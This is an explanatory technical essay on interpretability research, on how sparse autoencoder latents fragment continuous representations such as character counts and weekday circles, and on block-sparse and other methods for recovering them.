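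Ameisen and colleagues measured how well attribution graphs predict the effects of interventions. Across 20 prompts, they compared one latent's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first latent from the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. In a broader test on the 18-layer model, the predicted and actual changes one layer after an intervention pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the errors grew over later layers. Neither test separated latents that tile a manifold from other latents, so we can't tell from these results how much of the error comes from fragmentation.

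In the most relevant comparison, Goodfire reports that moving activations along a manifold changes behaviour more cleanly and precisely than adding a vector in a fixed direction, as conventional steering does. This supports the geometric argument, but a steering vector needn't be the direction of a single latent. A closer test would change Haiku's character count by the same amount in two ways, by adjusting a single latent and by moving along the curve, then compare the effects on line breaks and unrelated predictions.

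## Can the fragments be regrouped, or avoided in the first place?

Researchers can regroup some of the fragments after training, but not reliably. Dictionaries built from small blocks of directions avoid much of the fragmentation on synthetic data and in image models, although some shapes still split between blocks. Early results from language models are similar, though reconstruction is slightly worse.

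### Why similar directions aren't enough

One way to regroup latents is to cluster those with similar decoder directions, as Engels and colleagues did to find circles of days and months. This works only if a manifold's latents have similar directions, and Bhalla and colleagues note that latents capturing a manifold compactly may be almost perpendicular. If four latents represent a circle, the cosine similarity is 0 between neighbours and −1 between opposites, so clustering by similarity would not group any of them together.

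Latents that tile a manifold don't necessarily have similar directions either. The cosine similarity threshold of 0.5 that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral connects neighbouring latents on an evenly tiled circle only if there are at least six of them, and neighbours on a curve that spans more dimensions can be less similar. A lower threshold would connect more of them, but it would also connect latents from unrelated manifolds whose subspaces overlap.

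### Grouping latents by when they fire

Bhalla and colleagues group latents by their firing patterns instead. They use the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets and which neuroscientists have also fitted to the firing of nerve cells. The method has five steps:

1. Run the autoencoder on many inputs and record only whether each latent is on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$).
2. Fit a probability distribution over these patterns, with a constant $C$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

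$$\log p(s) = C + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} s_i s_j J_{ij}$$

3. Treat the size of each coupling $J_{ij}$, ignoring its sign, as the strength of a link, and use a standard algorithm to find communities of strongly linked latents.
4. Keep a community if its activations vary mainly along a few dimensions, as they should for a manifold.
5. Project the network's activations onto the subspace that the community's decoder directions span, and look at the shape.

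The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent fires, so one that fires on almost every input isn't linked to every other latent. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the association between two latents that remains after the model accounts for all the others. Suppose latents for "Monday" and "meeting" often fire together because both words are common in office emails. If the dictionary also has a latent for office emails, the direct coupling between the first two can be close to zero. Without that latent, the model may link them even though they belong to different manifolds.

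Two latents with a positive coupling tend to fire together, and two with a negative coupling tend to exclude each other. Either kind of coupling can link latents on the same manifold, so the third step ignores the sign. Bhalla and colleagues then average the signs within each group. An average near 1 in a small group indicates compact capture. In a large group, an average near −1 indicates shattering, and one near 0 indicates dilution.

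Non-negative activations make this distinction harder to draw. Suppose four latents represent a circle perfectly, and the circle is present in only some inputs. Latents for opposite directions never fire together, so two of the six pairs have negative couplings. The other four pairs have positive couplings because their latents fire only when the circle is present. The average sign is therefore 1/3, which could be mistaken for dilution even though the representation is compact.

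### What regrouping recovered

To compare measures of similarity, Bhalla and colleagues took the top three latents for each of three manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B: colours, days of the week and temperature. A good measure should give high values within each trio and low values between trios. They tried five:

- the cosine similarity of decoder directions
- the probability that one latent fires when the other does
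- the correlation between the latents' activation strengths
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents fire together with how often they would by chance
- the Ising couplings

The Ising couplings and the simple firing probability separated the trios most clearly. Decoder similarity and correlation failed to separate them.

This test is small, with only nine of the 36 pairs coming from the same manifold. It may also have disadvantaged decoder similarity, because the step-by-step selection that Bhalla and colleagues use in their other experiments favours latents that point in different directions. If they chose the trios this way, the selection partly explains the low decoder similarity within them. The test also gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the firing probability, which requires only counting. The difference in computation matters because a dictionary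 of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs.

They applied the full method to a BatchTopK dictionary of that size. It recovered communities for temperature, colours and political bias, three of the concepts they had already studied with labelled text. It also found a manifold that orders scientific statements by how much measurement error or imprecision they involve. This is the most useful result, because no one had to name the quantity in advance.

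For days and colours, plots of a community reproduced the shape better when researchers projected the original activations onto the community's subspace than when they decoded the latents' own activations. The projection bypasses the encoder, as in Sinii and Balagansky's test on character count, so it checks only the latents' directions.

Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call regrouping an unreliable workaround. Some latents respond to several things, which muddles the firing patterns. A latent that fires on years ending in 7 and on house numbers ending in 7 belongs in two groups, but the community algorithm puts it in only one. Dilution also makes regrouping harder. Latents that always fire together or always exclude one another form clear communities, but diluted latents have a mixture of positive and negative couplings and often don't. Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama. Goodfire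 also doubts that processing latents after training is the most efficient approach. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried several such methods on dictionaries for image models, including one based on Ising couplings, without much success.

### Selecting whole blocks

The alternative is to change the dictionary so that a manifold can switch on as one unit. Fel and colleagues do this with the block-sparse featurizer. Each block $g$ has $b$ directions, which form the columns of a matrix $D_g$, and a list $z_g$ of $b$ numbers, which can be negative. The reconstruction is

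$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g$$

where $S$ is the small set of active blocks. Sparsity applies to the number of active blocks, and all $b$ numbers inside an active block are free to vary.

Penalizing the length of each block's activations, $\|z_g\|$, removes the reward for tiling. A block of two perpendicular unit directions reproduces any point on a unit circle with $\|z_g\| = 1$, so the penalty is the same all the way round the circle and a second block can't reduce it. With four ordinary latents, the L1 penalty averages 1.27, and adding more latents can reduce it.

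Fel and colleagues built three versions, which differ in how they compute the numbers $a_g$ for each block and how they select blocks.

| Version | Encoder | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | learned separately from the decoder | keep the $k$ blocks with the largest $\lVert a_g \rVert$ |
| Grassmannian | the decoder's own directions, perpendicular within each block, with one learned scale | keep the $k$ blocks with the largest $\lVert a_g \rVert$ |
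| Group Lasso | learned separately from the decoder | shrink every block and drop those that reach zero |

In the Group Lasso version, the shrinking step is

$$z_g = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\|a_g\|},\, 0\right) a_g$$

It shortens each block's contribution without changing its direction within the block, and training adds a penalty on the total length. All three versions select blocks by length alone. Rotating a block's directions and its numbers together changes nothing, so a single coordinate inside a block can't be interpreted on its own. Researchers use the block's length to measure how strongly the concept is present, and the principal components of its contributions to see how the concept varies.

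### A shorter description

Widening a block always lowers reconstruction error, so that error can't show how large a block should be. Fel and colleagues instead compared dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to specify an activation to a given accuracy. These bits encode which blocks are active, the numbers inside them, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

Most of the saving comes from the list of active units. Take 32,768 directions with 64 active. Specifying which 64 are active takes

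$$\log_2 \binom{32768}{64} \approx 664 \text{ bits}$$

If the same directions are grouped into 8,192 blocks of four, with 16 blocks active, listing the active blocks takes only about 164 bits. Both codes still contain 64 numbers.

On DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the block codes were shorter than single-direction codes at every dictionary width and sparsity tested. Blocks of two to four directions worked best, and even blocks with room for 16 used about three on average. But the comparison assumes that every possible set of 64 latents is equally likely. Latents that tile a manifold fire in predictable combinations, so a code that exploited this would need fewer bits. Part of the block codes' advantage therefore comes from applying this assumption to ordinary autoencoders.

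### Lighting, shadows and pretzels

Besides the single block for curves in InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found blocks in DINOv3 that respond to lighting. They rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving the sun around and above them. They looked for blocks whose contribution changed with the light in the same way for all the objects. One block tracked how much sunlight reached the object, at every height of the sun, and another tracked the cast shadow. Because the rendering program sets the lighting, they could check the first block against the true brightness.

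They also picked the single unit that best detected each image class in a large labelled dataset. The best blocks detected classes better than the best single directions at every sparsity. The maps of where blocks fired were also smoother, by a factor of about five with four directions per block and 64 active. This reduces the holes that appear when ordinary latents each fire on only part of an object.

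In SDXL, an image generator, setting a block for pretzels to different values produced different pretzels. When a grid was fitted to the curved set of values that the block takes on real images, nearby grid positions gave similar pictures, but moving along one axis didn't correspond to anything nameable. Finding the right subspace therefore doesn't by itself give the manifold meaningful coordinates.

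### An independent test

When Jerpelea and Ananthram repeated the synthetic experiment with the Grassmannian version, the blocks recovered less than the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported. Their data again had 128 straight and curved features, with four present in each data point. They gave the featurizer favourable settings, with 256 blocks (twice the number of features), four blocks active at a time, and three directions per block. They scored each feature using the block that fired most consistently with it.

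They also regrouped the latents of an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of parameters. One of their methods uses partial correlation, the correlation between two latents after removing what the other latents explain. The table shows the average $R^2$ when features occurred independently and when some tended to occur together.

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
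| Single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Latents regrouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Latents regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping recovers most of the difference when features are independent, but less when they are correlated, because latents from different manifolds then also fire together. Concepts in real text are rarely independent, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to language models.

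Jerpelea and Ananthram then trained ten block-sparse featurizers that differed only in their random seed. Each straight line, sphere, helix and torus almost always had a single block that recovered it, while results for the other shapes varied from run to run. For every feature, at least one of the ten runs had a single block that recovered it. When one block wasn't enough, the feature usually split between exactly two.

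The two blocks in each of these splits cover nearly perpendicular parts of the manifold's subspace, and both are needed to reconstruct a point, whereas tiles would cover different stretches of the manifold. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training and found that both blocks start representing the same feature early, become somewhat similar and then move apart. They suggest that each block keeps learning from what the other misses. But they don't fully understand why the split lasts, since the two blocks would reconstruct best by firing together and the limit on active blocks discourages that.

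Neither the number of blocks nor the sparsity setting explains the splits. Using exactly as many blocks as features didn't prevent them, and raising the number of active blocks from four to eight split every feature.

Their remedy, called Tournament Top-K, changes how the featurizer selects blocks:

1. Go through the blocks from strongest to weakest.
2. Skip a block if its directions overlap by more than 0.1 with those of a block already accepted, and record a win for the accepted one.
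3. Stop when $k$ blocks have been accepted.
4. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, let the one with more wins exclude the other from then on.

The contests start only after about 16 passes through the data, because many blocks that overlap early in training settle on different features later. If two blocks share a feature, they win on different inputs, and each has to learn to reconstruct the whole feature alone. Their overlap then rises until one of them wins permanently. On the correlated data, the contests raised the share of manifolds that the featurizer recovered well from 0.77 to 0.90.

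### Blocks of the wrong size

A fixed block size can be too large for some features and too small for others. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw blocks of three that had merged up to three unrelated straight-line features. Haiku's character-count manifold occupies about six dimensions, so blocks of three would have to split it.

They tried a mixture of blocks with one, two and three directions, but the features didn't settle in blocks of the right size. The larger blocks had greater lengths and were selected most of the time. Dividing by the expected length favoured the single directions instead. A correct assignment would have had a lower loss, but once a feature had settled in a block early in training, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time.

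Block-sparse featurizers trained on DINOv3 and another image model, CLIP, again split most features between several blocks. The features tested showed a clear effect only when quite a few blocks were switched off at once.

Labels can help keep a concept in one block, though they are least available for manifolds that nobody has thought to look for. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, used outlines of objects in photographs to choose each block's starting directions and guide its training on DINOv3. A language model then judged whether pairs of the image regions that most strongly activated a block shared a specific meaning. It judged that 93 per cent of the pairs did, compared with 68 per cent when blocks had the same labels during training but not the guided start or adjustable loss weights. There was a smaller benefit for object types without labels. One selected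 block detected 66 per cent of the image crops that contained such an object, compared with 59 per cent.

### Blocks in language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks suit images better than language, whose structure may be more hierarchical or depend more on order in time. Dalili and Mahdavi got more encouraging results with a similar design, which they trained on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B with an extra penalty that discourages a block from using more dimensions than it needs. In synthetic tests, the penalty lowered the effective dimension of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2 and left blocks for eight-dimensional features almost unchanged.

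For GPT-2, they compared 4,096 blocks of six directions with ordinary dictionaries of the same total width.

| Measure | Best ordinary autoencoder | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption of first-letter features | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Absorption within families such as weekdays | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Language-model performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |

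The last row measures how well GPT-2 predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. The third row is the most relevant to fragmentation. With each method limited to six directions per family, one block holds more information about which weekday is present than six separate latents do. The second row is a less fair comparison, because it treats a whole block as one unit but scores ordinary latents individually. The ordinary dictionaries were also trained without the normalised inputs that the blocks received, which may account for some of the differences.

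In Mistral, they selected eight blocks that responded to month names, compared with 77 latents in the ordinary dictionary. Those blocks contain 64 directions, so the number of units fell by nearly 90 per cent but the number of directions fell by only about 17 per cent. The two most active blocks accounted for 67 per cent of the eight blocks' activity, and within one of them the months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

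In prompts where a month name should come next, removing the selected month block's subspace from Mistral's activations lowered the probability of a month name from 86 to 41 per cent. Removing unrelated subspaces had almost no effect. Mistral therefore uses the block to predict month names, but it also uses directions outside the block.

Blocks, too, may merge separate manifolds. One GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the block's six dimensions. GPT-2 might represent these as parts of a larger concept of time, or the block might have had enough dimensions to fit several manifolds.

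### Other dictionaries for manifolds

Some designs divide activation space into regions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses a mixture of factor analysers, in which each region has a centre and a few directions of local variation. This can describe a bent shape patch by patch, and it scales to thousands of subspaces. But a mixture assumes that each activation comes from one region, whereas the activation for "Tuesday" near the end of a line is a sum of contributions from several manifolds. In Fel and colleagues' synthetic test, the method recovered 38 per cent of the variance. Adding up the contributions of the same subspaces raised this to 88 per cent. On Llama's layer 19, Bhalla and colleagues found that the method explained about 55 per cent of the variance, compared with more than 84 per cent for standard autoencoders.

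*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, by Lu, Zhu and colleagues, combines a sparse autoencoder with a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over its latents. They prove that the best solutions recover certain kinds of data spread over a union of manifolds, and they report sparser codes without worse reconstruction, including on language-model activations. If each data point lies on only one manifold in the union, then, as with a mixture, the proof doesn't cover sums of points from several manifolds.

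Bhalla and colleagues explain why a dictionary that reconstructs activations by averaging between reference points has difficulty with sums of features. If an activation combines a day of the week with a character count, a nearby reference point has to represent both. Seven days and ten ranges of character count would require 70 reference points, none of which would lie on either manifold alone. A dictionary that adds contributions needs only 17 units, even if it tiles both manifolds.

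Bilinear autoencoders change what a latent can compute. In *Finding Manifolds with Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), Dooms and Gauderis use latents that are quadratic functions of the activation, built from products of two weighted sums. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular directions of length one in the plane of a circle, then

$$(u_1 \cdot x)^2 + (u_2 \cdot x)^2$$

has the same value all the way round it. One quadratic latent can therefore detect the whole circle, which a single ReLU latent can't do. Dooms and Gauderis present the method as a first step.

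Group crosscoders use a known symmetry instead. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) trained one shared set of latents on InceptionV1's activations for rotated and reflected copies of the same images. Detectors for curves at different orientations then fall into one family, because rotation turns each into the next. The method only works if researchers know the transformation in advance and can apply it to the input. That is easy for images but harder for most quantities in text, though wrapping the same passage at different widths would do something similar for the number of characters in a line.

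## Should each fragment be counted as a feature?

A fragment should not be counted as a feature without further evidence. A latent that covers one stretch of a continuous quantity fails most tests for being a separate feature, although the tests don't always agree. A latent for Tuesday is more plausibly a feature than one for a count of 35 to 55 characters. The distinction matters because published counts of "features" are usually counts of latents.

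### Ten, one, six or 150

Gurnee and colleagues describe Haiku's character count in four ways: as the activations of ten latents, as one curve, as a position in a six-dimensional subspace, and as the output of 150 probes, one for each count. They used the latents to orient themselves, the subspace to intervene, the curve to understand how the model builds and uses the count, and the probes to help analyse the weights of attention heads.

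Most of these numbers depend on researchers' choices. There are 150 probes because the widest lines had 150 characters. Six dimensions hold 95 per cent of the variance among the average activations but only 82 per cent among the probes' weights, so a fixed threshold could give two different dimension counts for the same quantity. Researchers found the ten latents by searching one dictionary for smooth tuning curves. Counting "one curve" also means treating line width as a separate quantity, although some latents respond to particular combinations of character count and line width.

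Public statements about dictionaries have the same ambiguity. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported finding 16 million features. That number is the dictionary width, which the researchers chose before training, and it includes dead latents. OpenAI defined features as patterns of activity that it hoped people could interpret, so the figure is a fair count of latents. Anthropic similarly announced that it had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. But an Anthropic information sheet describes "many millions of features" as represented inside the model, and a count of latents isn't enough to support that claim about the model itself.

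Counting latents could overstate or understate the number of features. In the simulation by Michaud and colleagues, 97 of every 100 latents tiled a single manifold. Olah argued in Anthropic's July 2024 updates that models have far more features than dictionaries contain. A dictionary with 13 million features included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which implies at least a hundred times as many features.

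That estimate assumes that every place has its own feature. If Claude stores locations on a surface, as on a map, many intersections could be points on one manifold. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the broader objection in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that a network can encode knowledge of something without having a dedicated representation for it. A chess program, for instance, could move knights correctly using many small circuits and heuristics, with no single feature for the rule.

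### Two tests of irreducibility

Engels and colleagues define a feature broadly, as a function that assigns a list of one or more numbers to some of the inputs. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

- **Separable:** the parts are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
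- **Mixture:** on some share of the inputs, $b$ is always zero, and those inputs don't overlap with the rest. Their example is breeds of dog, if each breed has its own direction.

A continuous circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates aren't independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. It isn't a mixture either, because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

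A single latent passes both tests trivially, since one number can't be split into smaller parts. The tests are informative only for groups, and the result depends on which latents are in the group. On a circle with eight latents and the ideal sparse code, two latents 90 degrees apart never fire together. Tested as a pair, they form a mixture and count as two features, but all eight together trace an irreducible circle. Researchers therefore need to know which latents belong together before they can use the tests on fragments.

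Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with scores. For separability, they measure how much information one part gives about the other, using the rotation that makes this smallest. For mixtures, they find the thin band that contains the largest share of the feature's values $f$:

$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot f + c)^2\big]}\right)$$

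A higher score means that the feature is more like a mixture. With their setting of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the score works out as follows for three idealised ways to store the days of the week:

| Arrangement | Mixture score |
|---|---|
| Continuous circle | 22% |
| Seven points evenly spaced on a circle | 29% |
| Seven points, each on its own perpendicular direction | 86% |

The score depends much more on how many dimensions the days occupy than on whether the model uses the positions between them. The weekday circle can therefore score well as a single feature even if the model treats the days as seven separate states. Under the exact definition, however, seven fixed points always form a mixture, because a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the data. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their scores give a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility.

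### Continuity and privileged directions

Olah explains in the Anthropic updates why counting directions doesn't work for a manifold. If every ray through a circle were a feature, there would be infinitely many features. A dictionary has latents for only a finite number of these rays, so the number of latents measures how finely the dictionary samples the circle.

Olah suggested continuity as a reason to treat a manifold as one multidimensional feature. He left open whether some manifolds also have a privileged basis, a set of one-dimensional features that describes them most naturally. A uniform circle has no such basis. Engels and colleagues trained an autoencoder with ten latents on one, and noted that the latents spread out around the circle and that there was no natural choice of directions.

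The ranges in Haiku's character count are better candidates for features, because they recur across dictionary sizes. But the crosscoders could cause this recurrence, so it doesn't establish that the ranges are features of Haiku.

A direction can be useful even if it isn't privileged. Olah points out that a researcher who cares about only one property, such as whether the day is Tuesday, can still look for a single direction. A latent can therefore be a good detector for Tuesday without being a separate unit in the network.

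### Does the network use the fragment separately?

Engels and colleagues also considered a definition based on computation, which applies to a chosen set of prompts and an answer to measure. A subspace represents the relevant information if replacing that part of one prompt's activation with the same part of another prompt's always produces the other prompt's answer. The subspace is reducible if the model can process two perpendicular parts of it separately and the sum of the results still gives the right answer.

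A latent for 35 to 55 characters would almost certainly fail this test for line breaking in general, because changing the activation along one direction can't turn every count into every other count. But one direction might be enough for prompts with only two different counts. The result depends on the prompts, and Engels and colleagues didn't make this their main definition because it requires choosing them.

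The available evidence from Haiku favours counting the whole curve as one feature. The attention heads that compare character count with line width apply one linear map to the entire activation, which doesn't require ten separate ranges. A later neuron could still respond to just one range, since neurons have thresholds. Finding neurons that respond to the same ranges as the latents would be good evidence that the model uses the fragments.

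For days of the week, Engels and colleagues moved the representation in layer 5 of Mistral to a grid of positions covering 100 angles and a range of distances from the centre. The model's highest-scoring day depended on the angle. This suggests that Mistral uses the two dimensions together, but it doesn't show that the positions between days have meanings of their own. The experiment recorded only the highest-scoring day, so even a continuous representation would have produced separate regions.

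The description length of a single count can be the same whether we give its active latents or its position on the curve. Suppose two neighbouring latents out of ten are active at each count, and the nine possible pairs cover equal stretches of the curve. Specifying the pair takes about 3.2 bits, and the activations then give the position within that stretch. Specifying a position on the whole curve also takes about 3.2 bits more than specifying one within a single stretch. The curve gives a shorter description when we also describe the computation, because one rotation replaces up to 100 interactions between latents.

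### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies the criteria to three latents. For the 1980s, it assumes the simple code in which a year's representation is the sum of a decade part and a last-digit part.

| Criterion | 35 to 55 characters | Tuesday | The 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducibility | Part of a larger feature | Separate by the exact test, part of a circle by the scores | Separate from the last digit, perhaps not from other decades |
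| Continuity | Part of a curve | Mostly separate in Llama | Unclear |
| Stability | Similar range across dictionary sizes | Recurs across architectures, with different boundaries | Decade latents recur in most dictionaries |
| Shortest description | Curve, if we include the computation | Depends on whether the task uses the order of the days | Decades and digits separately |
| Separate use by the network | No evidence | Some evidence in Llama | Untested |

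The case for counting Tuesday as its own feature rests mainly on experiments by Gupta and colleagues, in which activations in Llama's later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days. Counting seven features fits that result but omits the order of the days, which the model needs for questions such as "What is two days after Tuesday?". A circle captures the order but includes values between days that Llama hardly uses. One way to combine the two descriptions is to count one circular feature with seven stable values.

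The criteria disagree about whether calendar years form one manifold. If decades and last digits are independent, the separability test splits the year into two features. Bhalla and colleagues treat years as one manifold, and the continuity criterion supports this view if the model places 1989 next to 1990, even though both the decade and the last digit change. Neither answer automatically makes the 1980s a feature, because the decades could still form one curve with a latent for each stretch.

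### The manifold as the unit

Bhalla and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should treat geometric objects as their basic units. Their best argument is that fragmented manifolds would explain three known problems: dictionaries that differ between runs, failed interventions on single latents, and misleading automatic labels.

But manifolds are also hard to count. The GPT-2 block that responds to days, months, years and seasons could contain one manifold for time or four smaller ones. Even when a manifold has a clean shape, the network may not compute with it, as Llama's circle of months shows.

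Bhalla and colleagues can reply that they treat manifolds as a working assumption, and that Llama's output changed smoothly when they moved activations along them. That smooth change is only moderate evidence of continuity, and it doesn't show where one manifold ends and another begins.

### Two descriptions of one object

Gurnee and colleagues describe Haiku's character count using both latents and a manifold, without choosing between them. Apart from reconstruction error, the activations of the ten latents completely specify the count, and so does a position on the curve. The computation can also be described either as many interactions between latents or as one rotation of the curve.

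If both descriptions are complete, though, we still don't know how many features there are. Gurnee and colleagues could reply that two descriptions can have the same content without being equally simple. They prefer the curve for describing how the model counts because it avoids the complexity tax, and they rely on latents for concepts that no one knows how to place on a curve. This is a sensible way to choose a description, but it makes the number of features depend on that choice. They expect other geometric structures to allow both descriptions, but they worked out the correspondence only for counts and similar quantities.

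### No privileged units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further). They argue that sparse autoencoders don't find such a set. Small dictionaries are incomplete because they miss information that larger ones contain, and many latents in large dictionaries aren't atomic because they combine simpler concepts.

Evidence that latents are not atomic comes from an autoencoder trained on another autoencoder's decoder directions. It described 49,152 latents using 2,304 parts, with an average of four parts per latent. Given descriptions of one latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

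There is no more reason to treat the parts as atomic than the latents themselves, since the parts come from another sparse autoencoder. They also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. Some look like accidents of spelling or association. For example, the parts of a latent for rugby included words starting with R and references to Ireland. On a circle of weekdays, the same method could split the direction for Tuesday into two axes that mean nothing individually.

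These problems weaken the case for the parts more than the case against the original latents. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the right units and are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary widths and using whichever works best for the task. Haiku's stable ranges may be an exception to their view on uniqueness, but Leask and colleagues tested only GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and no very large dictionaries.

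### Latents as working tools

Researchers can also use latents without deciding whether they are features. In a later review of the 2024 essay, Smith values sparse autoencoders as approximations and tools for exploration, but doubts that they reveal a network's "ground truth" variables. On this view, a latent's meaning is its use in the network, which can vary with context. In small Pythia models, Smith had looked at latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but many of them appeared to have more specific roles across a whole dataset.

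This approach weakens one proposed safety strategy, which is to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. A list of useful approximations can't show that nothing is missing, and if a dangerous concept varied continuously, each latent for it might look harmless. Smith argues that the strategy was already doubtful because it assumes that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds, and a longer list wouldn't tell us which the network uses.
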